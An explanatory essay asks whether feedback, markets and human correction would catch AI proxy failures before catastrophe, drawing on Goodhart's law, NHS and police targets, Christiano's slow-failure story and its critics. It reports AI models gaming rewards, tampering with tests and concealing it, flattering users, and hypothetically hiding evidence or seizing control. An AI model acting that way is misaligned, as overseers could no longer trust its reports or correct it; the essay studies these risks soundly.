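# Would markets, feedback and human correction catch AI proxy failures before they become catastrophic?

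## The slow failure story and the objection that people would correct it

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that people want but cannot measure directly. Police forces use reported crimes as a proxy for all crimes, and schools use exam results as a proxy for learning. AI developers depend heavily on proxies because they train a system by scoring what it does, and the score has to come from something a person or program can measure, such as a user's rating or a passed test. Sometimes the score keeps rising while the intended goal stalls or gets worse, which is called a proxy failure.

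Some AI safety researchers think that many proxy failures together could end in catastrophe without any single system suddenly taking over. People would hand more and more decisions to AI, each system would do well by its own measure, and people would gradually lose control. Critics doubt this because customers complain, firms lose money and regulators investigate, so people ought to catch and punish gaming (raising the proxy by means that do not serve the intended goal) long before it adds up to a catastrophe. The dispute is largely about how far corrective feedback extends, meaning any process by which a bad result leads someone to change or remove the system that caused it.

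### Proxies and Goodhart's law

From 2000 the British government had a target that patients in England should be able to see a family doctor within 48 hours. By 2005, according to the Health Foundation's *GP waiting times* (2019), doctors' practices reported that 99.9% of patients could get an appointment in time, but only 74% of patients said a doctor had seen them within 48 hours. Some practices improved their figures by refusing to book appointments further ahead. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, cite a survey in which 30% of patients said their practice would not let them book three or more working days in advance.

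Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, in which a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it to control something. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

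Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms behind the law. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, needs no bad behaviour at all. Suppose the proxy M equals the goal G plus random error e:

M = G + e

Picking the cases with the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for lucky error. If G and e are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, a case with M = 4 has an average G of 2. This problem affects every imperfect measure. But G still rises with M on average, so the result is disappointing but not yet a proxy failure in the sense above.

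The other mechanisms can be worse, because M can rise while G stays the same or falls. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes M into a range where its old relation to G no longer holds, as when the wind is too strong for a gauge to read correctly. In causal Goodhart, someone changes M in a way that bypasses G, as when a teacher alters students' marks without teaching them anything. In adversarial Goodhart, another party manipulates the measure for its own aims, as the doctors' practices did with their appointment books.

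Optimising a proxy does not always lead to bad results. Bevan and Hood also report that the share of patients in English emergency departments who waited more than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, after a target with real penalties was introduced. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point more generally, saying that the effect of optimising a proxy depends on the measure, the choices open to whoever is optimising, and the setting. But a met target looks the same from outside whether all is well or the organisation has neglected what nobody measured, met the target without serving its purpose, or made up the numbers.

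### How training pushes a system towards the measure

Much of the training of current language models uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to one question, a program or a person scores them, and the training procedure makes the better-scoring answers more likely. In one common variant, the strength and direction of the push for each answer is

A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r is the answer's score, r̄ the average score of its group and σ the spread within the group. The intended goal appears nowhere in the formula. It shapes the model only so far as r reflects it.

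In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on a deliberately poor proxy for legal work. The proxy rewarded case citations, legal jargon and length, but not correctness. The average proxy score rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the share of correct answers on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50%, which is chance level, to 7%. The model had mostly stopped answering. The share of its replies that contained a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. The reward kept growing with length up to about 308 words, more than the model had room to write, so replies were cut off before the answer, which was supposed to come last. Sahoo and Shenk cannot yet say whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer.

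This experiment is weak evidence for a slow catastrophe, since a law firm that bought such a model would return it the same day. But it does isolate the mechanism, showing that once the score stopped tracking the goal, nothing in training corrected the model.

Less crude proxies take longer to diverge from what they are meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a typical pattern in which high scores go with real quality early in training, and surface features take over only after optimisation has pushed the model into unfamiliar kinds of output. People may therefore come to trust a measure while it is still reliable.

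Gaming also occurs when nobody designed the measure to be bad. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes AI agents that write the expected test results straight into their code or tamper with the tests that check their work, sometimes against explicit instructions. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) finds a similar tendency in models with no training on the task, and treats it as a structural consequence of giving capable models proxy objectives.

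### Christiano's story

In March 2019, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, extended this mechanism from single systems to a whole society in his post *What failure looks like*. The post describes what would happen if people failed to solve intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want, though Christiano wrote in the comments that his median expectation was that people would manage well enough to avoid catastrophe. Part I, "You get what you measure", is the slow failure story.

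The slow failure story begins with a bias in trial and error, which favours goals that are easy to measure over short periods, such as reported satisfaction rather than a good life, or less reported crime rather than less actual crime. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and repeat the ones that work. This method doesn't work for helping Bob find out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good.

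People far more optimistic about AI than Christiano have since made a similar point about training. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that AI is easy to train on a task in proportion to how easily people can verify the results. Verification is easier when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checks are fast, low in noise and easy to run in bulk, and solutions can be ranked. A new diet does poorly on these criteria because it is easy to propose but takes years to evaluate. Andrej Karpathy, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, also called verifiability the best predictor of what AI will do well. Wei looks forward to a world in which AI solves whatever people can measure, while Christiano worries about what they can't measure.

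The second step is that AI widens the gap. Institutions already favour what they can measure, and machine learning lets them search through vastly more strategies for raising those measures. People thinking and talking about the future they want get no comparable boost, so their relative influence shrinks. Tobias Baumann, a researcher who commented on the post, asked why AI should worsen a problem as old as organisations. Christiano replied that machine learning consists largely of methods that try many things and do more of what works. He conceded that this was not a necessary feature of AI. AI would not widen the gap if it could pursue hard-to-measure goals equally well.

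Then the proxies stop matching the goals they stand for. Companies profit at first by serving customers, and eventually by manipulating them and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. Legislators pass laws that seem to help.

Christiano wrote that for a while "we will be able to overcome these problems" by recognising them, improving the proxies and adding restrictions. Both sides of the dispute expect successful repairs in the early years, so examples of gaming that people caught and fixed neither refute the slow failure story nor confirm it.

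They differ on the next step, in which the patching becomes too complex for human reasoning. People leave that job to trial and error as well, so the correcting system also pursues something easy to measure, perhaps over a longer period. Millions of systems, each optimising its own simple goal, then work against large attempts at reform.

In Christiano's story, there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people sense it, but their reform movements are badly aimed. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree in good faith, partly because people do get richer for a while. Christiano called this ending "going out with a whimper" and added in the comments that the whole period might look quite short to an outside observer. Some readers complained that the story was too vague to judge.

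Part II of the post is about systems that seek influence. Training might produce them by accident, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Such systems would behave well until some crisis made it advantageous to stop, which would cause a sudden breakdown.

### The objection

Donald Hobson, in a comment under Christiano's post, argued that AI systems would struggle to reach the harmful stage. He imagined systems somewhat better than those of 2019 that learn by trial and error and hold positions of trust. One system, assigned to reduce crime, makes the crime-report forms longer, so fewer people fill them in and reported crime falls. People soon notice and fix it. The system "would have to do this and be patched many times", Hobson wrote, before it found a method that nobody would notice. Another system, controlling traffic lights, would have to cause several crashes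 that were plainly its fault before it learned to cause only those it could blame on somebody else, and its owners would probably have switched it off by then.

The argument is that a system has to search for ways of gaming its proxy, and the harmful actions it could get away with are few and hard to find. It would first try many that it could not get away with, and each would bring an outcry, a repair and more caution about the next deployment. Hobson allowed that a problem might develop slowly, but expected nothing much more powerful or worse aligned than modern capitalism.

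The English appointments target supports him up to a point, since gaming that voters could see and easily explain to a politician drew a response almost at once. During the 2005 election campaign, a patient complained about the target to the prime minister, Tony Blair, on live television. According to the Health Service Journal (HSJ 2005), those few minutes won a concession that doctors had sought for over a year.

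A weaker point in Hobson's argument is its assumption that a system learns what people notice only by being caught. That was reasonable for the systems he had in mind, but current models already know a good deal about people, and MIRI reports that agents reason explicitly about how to fool the program that grades them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that it exploited bugs, extracted hidden solutions and then tried to hide what it had done. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. So systems may not need to spend a long time being caught in public before they learn concealment, as Hobson expected, although METR did catch this model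 and said so publicly.

A later comment stated more sharply how much concealment this would require. The commenter was responding to an essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who doubted that AI would take over by out-planning humans. The commenter considered two ways AI systems could keep tampering with the evidence people use to judge their work until it was too late. Either society ignores a few worried researchers because everything seems to be going well, or everyone accepts the danger but firms carry on for fear of losing to competitors. In both cases, the commenter argued, the tampering must be hidden so well that business leaders expect no losses from it and no trouble with regulators. Such near-perfect concealment would be hard even for a superhuman system. Some bad effects would slip through and alarm people, and a firm that had used such a system would be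 like one that had hired a dishonest accountant.

Simple arithmetic gives this some support. If each act of tampering has a 5% chance of coming to light, and the chances are independent, then the probability that a hundred acts all stay hidden is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. An economy full of AI systems would provide many more than a hundred. But the result depends on the chances being independent. If all the acts share a feature that keeps people from seeing the harm, or from tracing it to its cause, then a hundred acts are no more likely to lead to discovery than one. The calculation also leaves out what people do after they find out.

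Other critics disputed the claim that patching would become too hard for human reasoning. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested in a comment on Christiano's post that people would use AI to improve their own reasoning. Carl Shulman, another researcher, thought that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo problems like Facebook maximising clicks. The commenter SoerenMind replied that this plan was most plausible if people could check the AI's proposed solutions, but that if they could, supervising AI would have been relatively easy in the first place.

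### Six conditions for correction

"People would correct it" is thus several claims in one. For corrective feedback to stop a given proxy failure, six things have to be true:

1. People notice that something is wrong.
2. Someone can check the work well enough to tell good results from results that only look good.
3. Someone with the power to change the system gains by doing so.
4. Where holding back alone would mean losing out to rivals, those who want to stop can act together.
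5. The change they make reaches the cause of the failure and does more than remove its visible signs.
6. They make it while they can still change course at a price they are able to pay.

The appointments target easily meets most of these conditions. Patients noticed the problem because they were the ones phoning for appointments, and anyone could check it with one call to the practice. An election gave the government a reason to act, and since one government had set the target for every practice, no practice had to move first. There was plenty of time to correct it because a booking rule is easy to reverse. The fifth condition is less clearly met. The Health Foundation notes that Scotland balanced its target for urgent appointments with another for advance bookings, but doubts that even the two together could reflect what patients want, which for some is mainly to see a doctor they know.

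The objection succeeds against a dangerous failure only if all six conditions hold for it, so the pessimist needs only one of them to fail. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all six would hold only about 53% of the time. That figure understates the chance of correction, because people usually get more than one attempt. They may find a problem next year that they missed this year, and a failed repair can lead to a better one.

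The pessimist also has to show that a condition for correction would break down in a failure that is both large and lasting, which ordinary scandals are not. Bevan and Hood describe eye clinics in Bristol that met their target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. By one estimate, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. Correction came too late to prevent this permanent harm, but the clinics, the health service and the government remained as easy to change as before. A slow catastrophe would require at least one of the conditions to stay broken across a great many systems for long enough that people lost the ability to change them.

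## Stating a failure precisely enough to judge it

People can apply the six conditions for correction only to a definite failure. The examples in Christiano's post are only a few lines each, and readers have complained that the story is too vague to judge or that its parts don't fit together. A few of these complaints, if correct, would mean that the danger isn't real, while the rest would mean only that it needs a better description.

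### How permanent, and how bad

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, went back to the post to quote examples of influence-seeking AI that he remembered. He found them "all very vague" and became less confident in the scenario. In one passage, a few automated systems fail after a local shock, which worsens the shock and causes more systems to fail. Ngo commented that the passage did not describe what the systems would be doing or distinguish recoverable shocks from unrecoverable ones. He asked whether AI would have to control armies for the damage to be permanent, or only basic infrastructure, and how well AI systems would have to cooperate to keep people from dealing with them one by one.

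That passage is from Part II of the post, but Part I has a similar gap. AI does not directly wipe people out in Part I, so the story describes an existential catastrophe only if the world gets stuck in a bad state, as Clarke pointed out in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020). Clarke added that Christiano had not made clear why people couldn't stop the trend before then, and suggested five reasons they might fail, ranging from competition between firms to resistance by the AI systems themselves.

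Christiano later gave an answer, which a reader copied into the comments under his post. He counts the catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, and thinks that power-seeking is the main route to lock-in, a state in which people can no longer change course by any means available to them. This makes the story clearer and easier to reject, because besides bad proxies it now requires that some systems try to gain or keep power and that enough of them succeed.

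Ngo had already questioned that part, arguing that the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so would have reason to police one another. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that military commanders in China's Warlord Era had turned on the state in large numbers without any strong agreement among themselves. Ngo thought that AI systems about as powerful as today's companies would struggle to cause a catastrophe if other systems opposed them, but that systems as powerful as countries could do so fairly easily.

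Readers also disagree about how bad the outcome would be. Clarke lists possibilities ranging from gradual extinction, to comfortable lives without real freedom, to a world that is better than today's but in which people have lost most of their say over the distant future. One commenter in a related discussion had always pictured people leading great lives with little control over what came next. The commenter mentioned this to about six others interested in AI safety, and all of them had instead found the story convincing as a description of a world worse than today's.

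Losing control is not obviously a harm in itself. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a very good outcome. Someone who predicts a catastrophe therefore has to name what people would lose besides control.

The danger may still be real, but vagueness can make a forecast seem more probable than it is. "AI will pursue proxies and people will lose influence" covers many futures, including mild and reversible ones. A reader who finds the whole range likely may overestimate the chance of the catastrophic ones.

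### The charge that nothing could refute it

In November 2025 the founders of the AI company Mechanize made a harsher complaint about stories of this type. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that AI trained by current methods will end up with alien preferences and kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues asked for a theory that also makes testable predictions about earlier and weaker systems. Without such predictions, they wrote, a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning no observation available today could count against it. They did not demand an existing hostile superintelligence as proof.

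The slow failure story meets this standard better than the book does, at least in its first step, the prediction that systems trained on proxies will game them. Anyone can check that on a weak system. One reader of the Mechanize essay pointed to a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego robot collected its reward by moving back and forth along one straight piece of track. Barnett and colleagues consider reward hacking (gaming the score used in training) and sycophancy (telling users what pleases them rather than what is true or useful) the most plausible future risks from AI, because existing systems already show both.

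The later steps are more open to objection. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions, watching for problems and fixing them. They expect a long period in which AI systems are hard to control but unable to take over. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not conquer the world. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's models, which became far more controllable through repeated patching from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

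In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply, S.K. gives two answers relevant to the slow story. The first is that OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered its users, which earned approval, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models forbade it. The model's behavior therefore followed the proxy rather than the stated intention, in a product with a very large number of users. The second is that patching can appear to work while the problem grows. S.K.'s example comes from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which a company's researchers cannot read a model's reasoning and so don't discover that it is misaligned until the next model turns against them. A fictional example can show that this is possible, but not that it is likely.

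Other readers replied that some dangers might appear only in very capable systems, so we have to give weight to logical arguments until experiments are possible. That is true, but it leaves the theory untestable in the meantime, which was the original complaint. A subtler defence is that whether a forecast can be tested depends on which forecast it is compared with. If a pessimist's and an optimist's forecasts agree about everything until 2035, no observation before then can favour either, and the pessimist's is no more at fault for this than the optimist's. Critics answer that a theory compatible with any observation, such as one on which the sky may or may not be green, is empty whatever its rivals predict.

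Both points apply to the slow failure story. The two sides agree about the early years, so testing the story means finding something they disagree about *before* the point of no return.

Believers in the charge and sceptics of it agree on some points. Barnett's best guess about how AI could go wrong is also gradual: people hand over real power while keeping their titles, and AI systems' values slowly drift. He thinks a peaceful and lawful transfer of power would probably be good or at least neutral, so on that point he disagrees with the pessimists mostly about values.

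### Dantzig's diet and two further objections

In the early 1950s George Dantzig, the mathematician who invented the simplex method for solving linear optimisation problems, had to lose weight and decided to let a computer plan his meals. He gave it data on more than 500 foods and a limit of 1,500 calories a day. Because diets had always left him hungry, he asked for the menu that would make him feel fullest. His proxy for fullness was the weight of the food without its water:

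F = Σ xᵢ(wᵢ − hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the amount of food i, wᵢ its weight per unit and hᵢ the weight of water per unit. The first menu looked odd but edible, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig recalled in *The Diet Problem* (1990) that his data source gave the water content of vinegar as zero.

Dantzig struck vinegar off the list, and the computer's next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four of them in a cup of hot water and spat it out. His doctor explained that the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. After Dantzig limited the cubes to three, the menu included two pounds of bran, and after he limited the bran, it included two pounds of molasses, which has similar nutrients. His wife, Anne, then put him on her own diet, using some good ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

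*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, posted by the forum contributor Grue_Slinky at the end of 2019, raises three objections to Part I. The first is that, historically, people who get a powerful new tool try it on everything, soon notice where it fails and stop using it there, usually without much harm. Grue_Slinky's example is that someone in 1950 might have feared that computers would make people forget love and justice because nobody could compute them, but that did not happen.

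One commenter replied that Christiano's story is about a world where AI runs a very large part of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, a situation with almost no historical precedent. Another pointed out that the early programs only made recommendations, so Dantzig could read the menu and dismiss it. The systems in the story act on their own and may do something unexpected before anyone realises.

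The second reply seems stronger, and Dantzig's account supports it. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought he was crazy because mathematicians solve such models to produce schedules "for others to follow, not for ourselves". Dantzig chose the proxy, ate the result and could change the program, so a mistake lasted about a day. A police chief who picks a bad measure doesn't suffer from it in the same way. The precedent gives good reason to expect correction when the same person sets the measure and bears the consequences, and much less reason otherwise.

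Grue_Slinky's second objection is that there is no evidence. Machine learning was already in wide use by the end of the 2010s, so if the story were true, some sign of it should have appeared, or its supporters should at least be able to give a date by which one would. Commenters answered that AI still had little economic weight, and offered two early signs: disputes about biased algorithms, since nobody can measure fairness directly, and social media feeds that select whatever holds people's attention. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had the opposite reaction to Grue_Slinky's, asking under Christiano's post whether this was a future catastrophe at all or "just a description of current events". The trend needs a better definition if one careful reader sees no sign of it and another thinks it is well under way.

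Seven years later the objection is somewhat weaker, because AI agents that game their tests are now common. But it is still reasonable to ask for a date, and the 90% reply makes having one more urgent. If the story applies only once AI runs nearly everything, nothing that happens at 20% or 50% can refute it, and a refutation at 90% may come too late to be useful. The story's supporters need to state what should already be visible at the lower levels.

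The third objection is that Christiano had no good reason to single out ease of measurement, because machine learning in 2019 had other weaknesses, and one could write a worrying story about the imbalances any of them caused. It needed huge amounts of data, so it might have improved the study of individual markets more than the study of national economies, which offer only a few hundred data points. It was also poor at learning what causes what.

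A commenter replied that developers would probably overcome the other weaknesses in time, and that measurement was the most likely to remain. Developers can usually see when a system has too little data, because it performs badly on its own score, but when the score itself is wrong, the system performs well on the only evidence they have. This seems a good reason to treat measurement separately, though it does not show that the resulting failures would be large.

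### Whether the story holds together

Carl Shulman doubted that the slow scenario could last. Separately, he thought Christiano's wording about how it ends led readers to imagine a future without armed force. He cited a Vox article whose author had concluded that the first scenario was about human irrelevance and did not exactly involve extinction. Shulman expected AI systems that pursue the wrong goals to end up controlling the armies, and he thought it would be clearer to say so.

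Christiano agreed about Part II. He said killer robots were not the first thing to worry about in Part I, because developers could probably train systems to do only what people would rate as acceptable on video. Things could go badly wrong while the videos still looked fine. Shulman pointed out that Christiano himself had described how an AI system might tamper with the camera. Christiano replied that most routes to tampering would pass through stages that showed hints of corruption, which a weaker AI could recognise and penalise. He expected this protection to fail eventually, but not until late.

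He also conceded that a robot takeover would follow soon afterwards, perhaps in about a year, and that Part I was misleading on this point. The slow phase and the armed takeover are therefore consecutive stages of one story and don't contradict each other. But if the interval is as short as a year, corrections that depend on elections, lawsuits or new laws would mostly have to begin before the trouble was obvious.

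Shulman's point is more fundamental. He expected people to use fairly well-aligned AI to align the rest, which would eliminate the half-aligned stage of the story. If people had lost the power to do that, he thought they would soon lose nearly everything else, so a half-aligned world would not last either way. The one exception he could imagine was a patchwork in which, for example, AI systems had taken over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems and robot army stayed under human control.

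In a simple model, each generation of AI helps align the next, and in doing so multiplies the gap between what AI systems pursue and what people want by a factor k. Ten generations shrink the gap to about 11% of its original size if k is 0.8, but make it about six times as large if k is 1.2. Shulman's argument is a reason to think that k will not stay close to 1, but the danger disappears only if k is below 1. SoerenMind doubted that people could assume k would be below 1, since partly aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment. Success would follow step by step if people and AI together could keep improving alignment as fast as intelligence grew, but SoerenMind called that a big assumption.

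Tobias Baumann points out that the problem is as old as organisations. That doesn't remove the risk, but it means anyone who blames AI for a proxy failure has to show that the same institution would have done better without AI.

Baumann's other objection, if right, would remove the risk. He argued that an AI with general intelligence should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure, just as people can. Christiano did not rule this out, but thought that getting there would in some sense require "solving alignment". Being able to pursue a goal is different from having been trained to pursue it. An intelligent system may understand what good policing is while its training still rewards it for a low number of complaints.

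Two other commenters thought this gap might be narrower than it looks. John Maxwell suggested that machine learning could also search for better measures, by trying many and keeping those that hold up best in new situations. Jan Kulveit suggested that human values might consist of fairly simple goals combined with a complex picture of the world, in which case good proxies could capture them. He warned, though, that the match might not survive further scaling. If either idea works in practice, most of the slow failure story no longer applies, so these are among the few objections that could end the dispute.

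### Turning one sentence into a testable claim

One of Christiano's examples is that law enforcement "will drive down complaints and increase reported sense of security", and will eventually do so by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. This prediction fits almost any city in any decade. A more specific case would be a city that lets an AI system handle complaints against the police and decide which calls officers answer first, and judges the system by the number of complaints.

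| What the claim must name | In this example |
|---|---|
| The proxy | Complaints recorded each year |
| The intended goal | Fewer people whom the police mistreat or fail to help |
| Who is harmed | People with a real grievance who give up on complaining, and those whom the police go on to treat in the same way |
| What would reveal it | A yearly survey that asks residents about their dealings with the police, whether or not they complained, run by a body independent of the police and of the AI system |
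| What would make it irreversible | The city can no longer handle complaints without the system, or the system can influence the survey or the officials who could remove it |

The number of complaints C depends on two things, the number of bad incidents H and the share q of incidents that lead to a complaint:

C = qH

If the survey indicates 5,000 incidents a year and the city records 1,000 complaints, q is 20%. Suppose complaints then fall to 600. If incidents have fallen to 3,000, q is still 20% and policing has improved. If there are still 5,000 incidents, q has dropped to 12%, and complaints have fallen only because people report fewer of the incidents. Clarke describes how even a limited system might cause this by offering better protection to people who don't file complaints. The city could not distinguish the two cases using its complaint figures. Similarly, New York's official crime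 figures did not match what its police officers said in interviews.

The claim also needs a comparison. When Clarke cited biased crime-prediction software as an early case of the problem, Rohin Shah asked whether people would prefer the alternative if it meant more crime, higher costs and the bias of human officers. Clarke agreed that the algorithm might sometimes be the better choice. For the complaints system, the natural comparison is with similar cities where people do the work.

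A testable version of the claim might be that, within three years, complaints in cities that use such a system will fall by at least a fifth compared with similar cities, while the number of incidents in the survey will not fall. If incidents fall in step with complaints, the claim is wrong. The gap between the two should also be wider where the system makes more of the decisions, so pessimists can make a testable prediction long before AI runs 90% of the economy.

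A critic could accept all of this and still expect the city to fix the problem. The two sides disagree about what happens after the survey results come out. Those who trust in correction should predict that within, say, two years, most of the cities will have stopped judging the system by complaints and the gap will have closed. A pessimist has to specify when such repairs will stop working, for example once AI systems also run the surveys and advise the council.

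Even a gap that stayed open for ten years would be a scandal but not yet lock-in, as long as the city could go back to human staff. The city could check this by handing the work to human staff for one week a year and recording the cost. A cost that rose every year would be a warning, visible even if residents were satisfied and complaints were at a record low.

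## Whether the people harmed would notice

Patients in England noticed what the 48-hour appointments target had done as soon as they tried to book ahead. Many bad results are harder to see. Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson described search goods, which buyers can judge before they pay, such as a coat in a shop, and experience goods, which they can judge only by using them, such as a restaurant meal. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even afterwards. A driver who has paid for a new gearbox knows that the car runs, but not whether the old gearbox needed replacing.

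One product can have all three kinds of quality. A company knows what an AI hiring system costs before it signs the contract, and it soon finds out whether the software crashes. It may never learn whether the system picked the right people, because it doesn't see how the rejected applicants would have done. Those applicants can't tell whether they were wrongly rejected, either. This harm is illegible, meaning that the people affected can't see it or can't trace it to its cause, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that no one is being harmed.

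### Taxis, computers and teeth

Economists measure cheating that customers can't see by sending out test customers whose needs they already know. *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) used this method on 348 taxi rides in Athens. Some passengers posed as locals, some as Greeks who didn't know the city and some as foreigners. The type of fraud depended on what the passenger seemed unable to check. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the way, and they were more likely to inflate the bills of foreigners, who seemed not to know the fare rules either.

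For *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers in markets for credence goods* (2016), Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter took computers with a known fault to repair shops in Austria. The average bill was about €70, but it was more than 80% higher when the customer mentioned that an insurer would pay, mainly because shops fitted unnecessary parts and charged for too many hours. The shops could expect insured customers to care less about the bill, though these customers were no worse than the others at judging a repair.

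*Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2020) describes an experiment in which a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists in Zurich, and 28% of them recommended treatment anyway. If dentists err independently, a patient wrongly advised to have a filling has a 72% chance of hearing otherwise from a second dentist, but would still not know which dentist to believe.

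Competition did not clearly help in Zurich, where dentists with many rivals nearby recommended unnecessary treatment about as often as the rest. Rasch and Waibel (2018), in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, used a motoring association's undercover tests of German garages and found less overcharging where competition was stronger, and more where a garage had little reason to worry about its reputation. So market pressure can restrain sellers even when buyers can't judge the work, though not reliably. Most of the Zurich dentists were also honest with a patient they could have misled.

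These results weaken the case for relying on customers to notice fraud. In each experiment, someone detected the fraud because they already knew the right route, the real fault or the true state of the teeth.

### Rape reports that police called unfounded

Researchers can't send a test victim to every police station, so they need another way to measure false crime figures. In 1994 New York's police commissioner, Bill Bratton, introduced Compstat, a system of mapped crime figures and regular, often combative meetings where local commanders had to answer for them. Other cities copied it. In *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability*, Eckhouse (2020) examined whether such systems lead police to alter the figures. This is hard to determine because researchers normally see the figures only after any changes have been made.

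Eckhouse found one kind of alteration that can show up in FBI data. American police can label a reported crime "unfounded", meaning they have concluded it didn't happen, and the FBI collects these labels. The label is easy to misuse for rape, because many people wrongly believe that false reports are common. Some reports are unfounded, so a high rate alone doesn't prove misuse. A jump in the rate when a city adopts Compstat is more suspicious, because there is no obvious reason for false reports to become more common then.

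The data covered 47 large cities from 1990 to 2013. Eckhouse compared each city with itself before and after adoption, and allowed for changes that affected all cities in the same year. After adoption, the share of rape reports that police called unfounded was 1.9 percentage points higher, an increase of about 28% relative to the average share of 6.8%.

Better record-keeping does not seem to explain the rise, because it should also have changed the unfounded share for car theft, which some owners report falsely to claim insurance, and for murder. Eckhouse found no meaningful change in either. Arrests for minor offences rose by at least 3,500 per city per year, while serious crime did not fall. The police also appeared to solve more rapes, but over half of that improvement came from the extra unfounded labels.

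The study can't rule out that something else changed in these cities around the time they adopted Compstat. It also misses most other kinds of manipulation, such as recording an assault as a lesser offence or discouraging a victim from reporting it, so the true amount may be much larger.

Eckhouse's model of the officers' choices explains how closer monitoring can make matters worse. An officer can shirk, do work with guaranteed results (a minor arrest, or an altered record), or take on a long investigation that may come to nothing. A supervisor who checks sees no difference between shirking and an investigation that has stalled, and penalises both. If m is the chance of a check, z the penalty and p the chance that the investigation succeeds, the payoffs are

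shirking: s − mz

guaranteed work: g

long investigation: l − (1 − p)mz

where s, g and l are what each choice is worth to the officer without monitoring. Take p = 0.4 and z = 10. Raising m from 10% to 50% increases the expected penalty for shirking from 1 to 5, as the supervisor hoped, but it also increases the expected penalty for investigating from 0.6 to 3. Guaranteed work carries no penalty at either level. Even an officer who cares about solving serious crimes may switch to work that is easy to count.

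### A second measure that nobody is gaming

One of Eckhouse's examples, from a journalist's account, is a series of related sexual assaults in a New York neighbourhood in 2002. Police under pressure to show weekly reductions in crime recorded them as trespassing or other minor offences. The attacks went on for two months and got worse. The police discovered the pattern only after they had caught the attacker, who confessed, and a detective had gone back through the complaints.

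These victims knew that somebody had harmed them. They couldn't see that other women had made similar reports, and the police had altered the figures that should have shown it. So the first condition for correction can fail even when every victim notices the harm, if the information never reaches anyone who could put it together.

A second measure can expose gaming of the first if the people doing the gaming don't control the second. The unfounded labels only partly meet this condition, because they came from the police. They were informative because few people had been judging the police by them. A measure may stop being useful once people are rewarded for doing well on it. If a mayor now set a target for unfounded reports, for example, officers could switch to methods that leave no trace.

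A survey of residents would be harder for the police to influence, but *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization* (Sparrow, 2015) found that most American departments did not regularly survey citizens' satisfaction. Outsiders can sometimes build a second measure from the raw records. Reporters at Scripps News sent police forces more than 100 public-records requests to study "exceptional clearance". This label lets police count a case as solved without an arrest when they have identified and located a suspect but something beyond their control prevents the arrest. Many forces used it so heavily that they seemed better at solving rapes than they were.

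Compstat's defenders also cite audits of crime reports. The Manhattan Institute's *Compstat and Its Enemies* reports that New York's police audited 47,510 crime reports in 2009 and found 1.5% in the wrong category, down from 4.4% in 2000. A state auditor who checked 17 precincts in 2000 also found no significant misreporting. These findings are evidence against the idea that the city's figures were mostly made up. But the police ran the first audit themselves, and no audit of existing reports can find crimes that officers never wrote down.

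### Users who like being misled

Much of what people ask chatbots for is a credence good, meaning they can't judge its quality even after receiving it. Someone who asks who was right in a quarrel, for example, usually has no correct answer to check the reply against. This makes sycophancy hard for users to spot, and they may even reward it.

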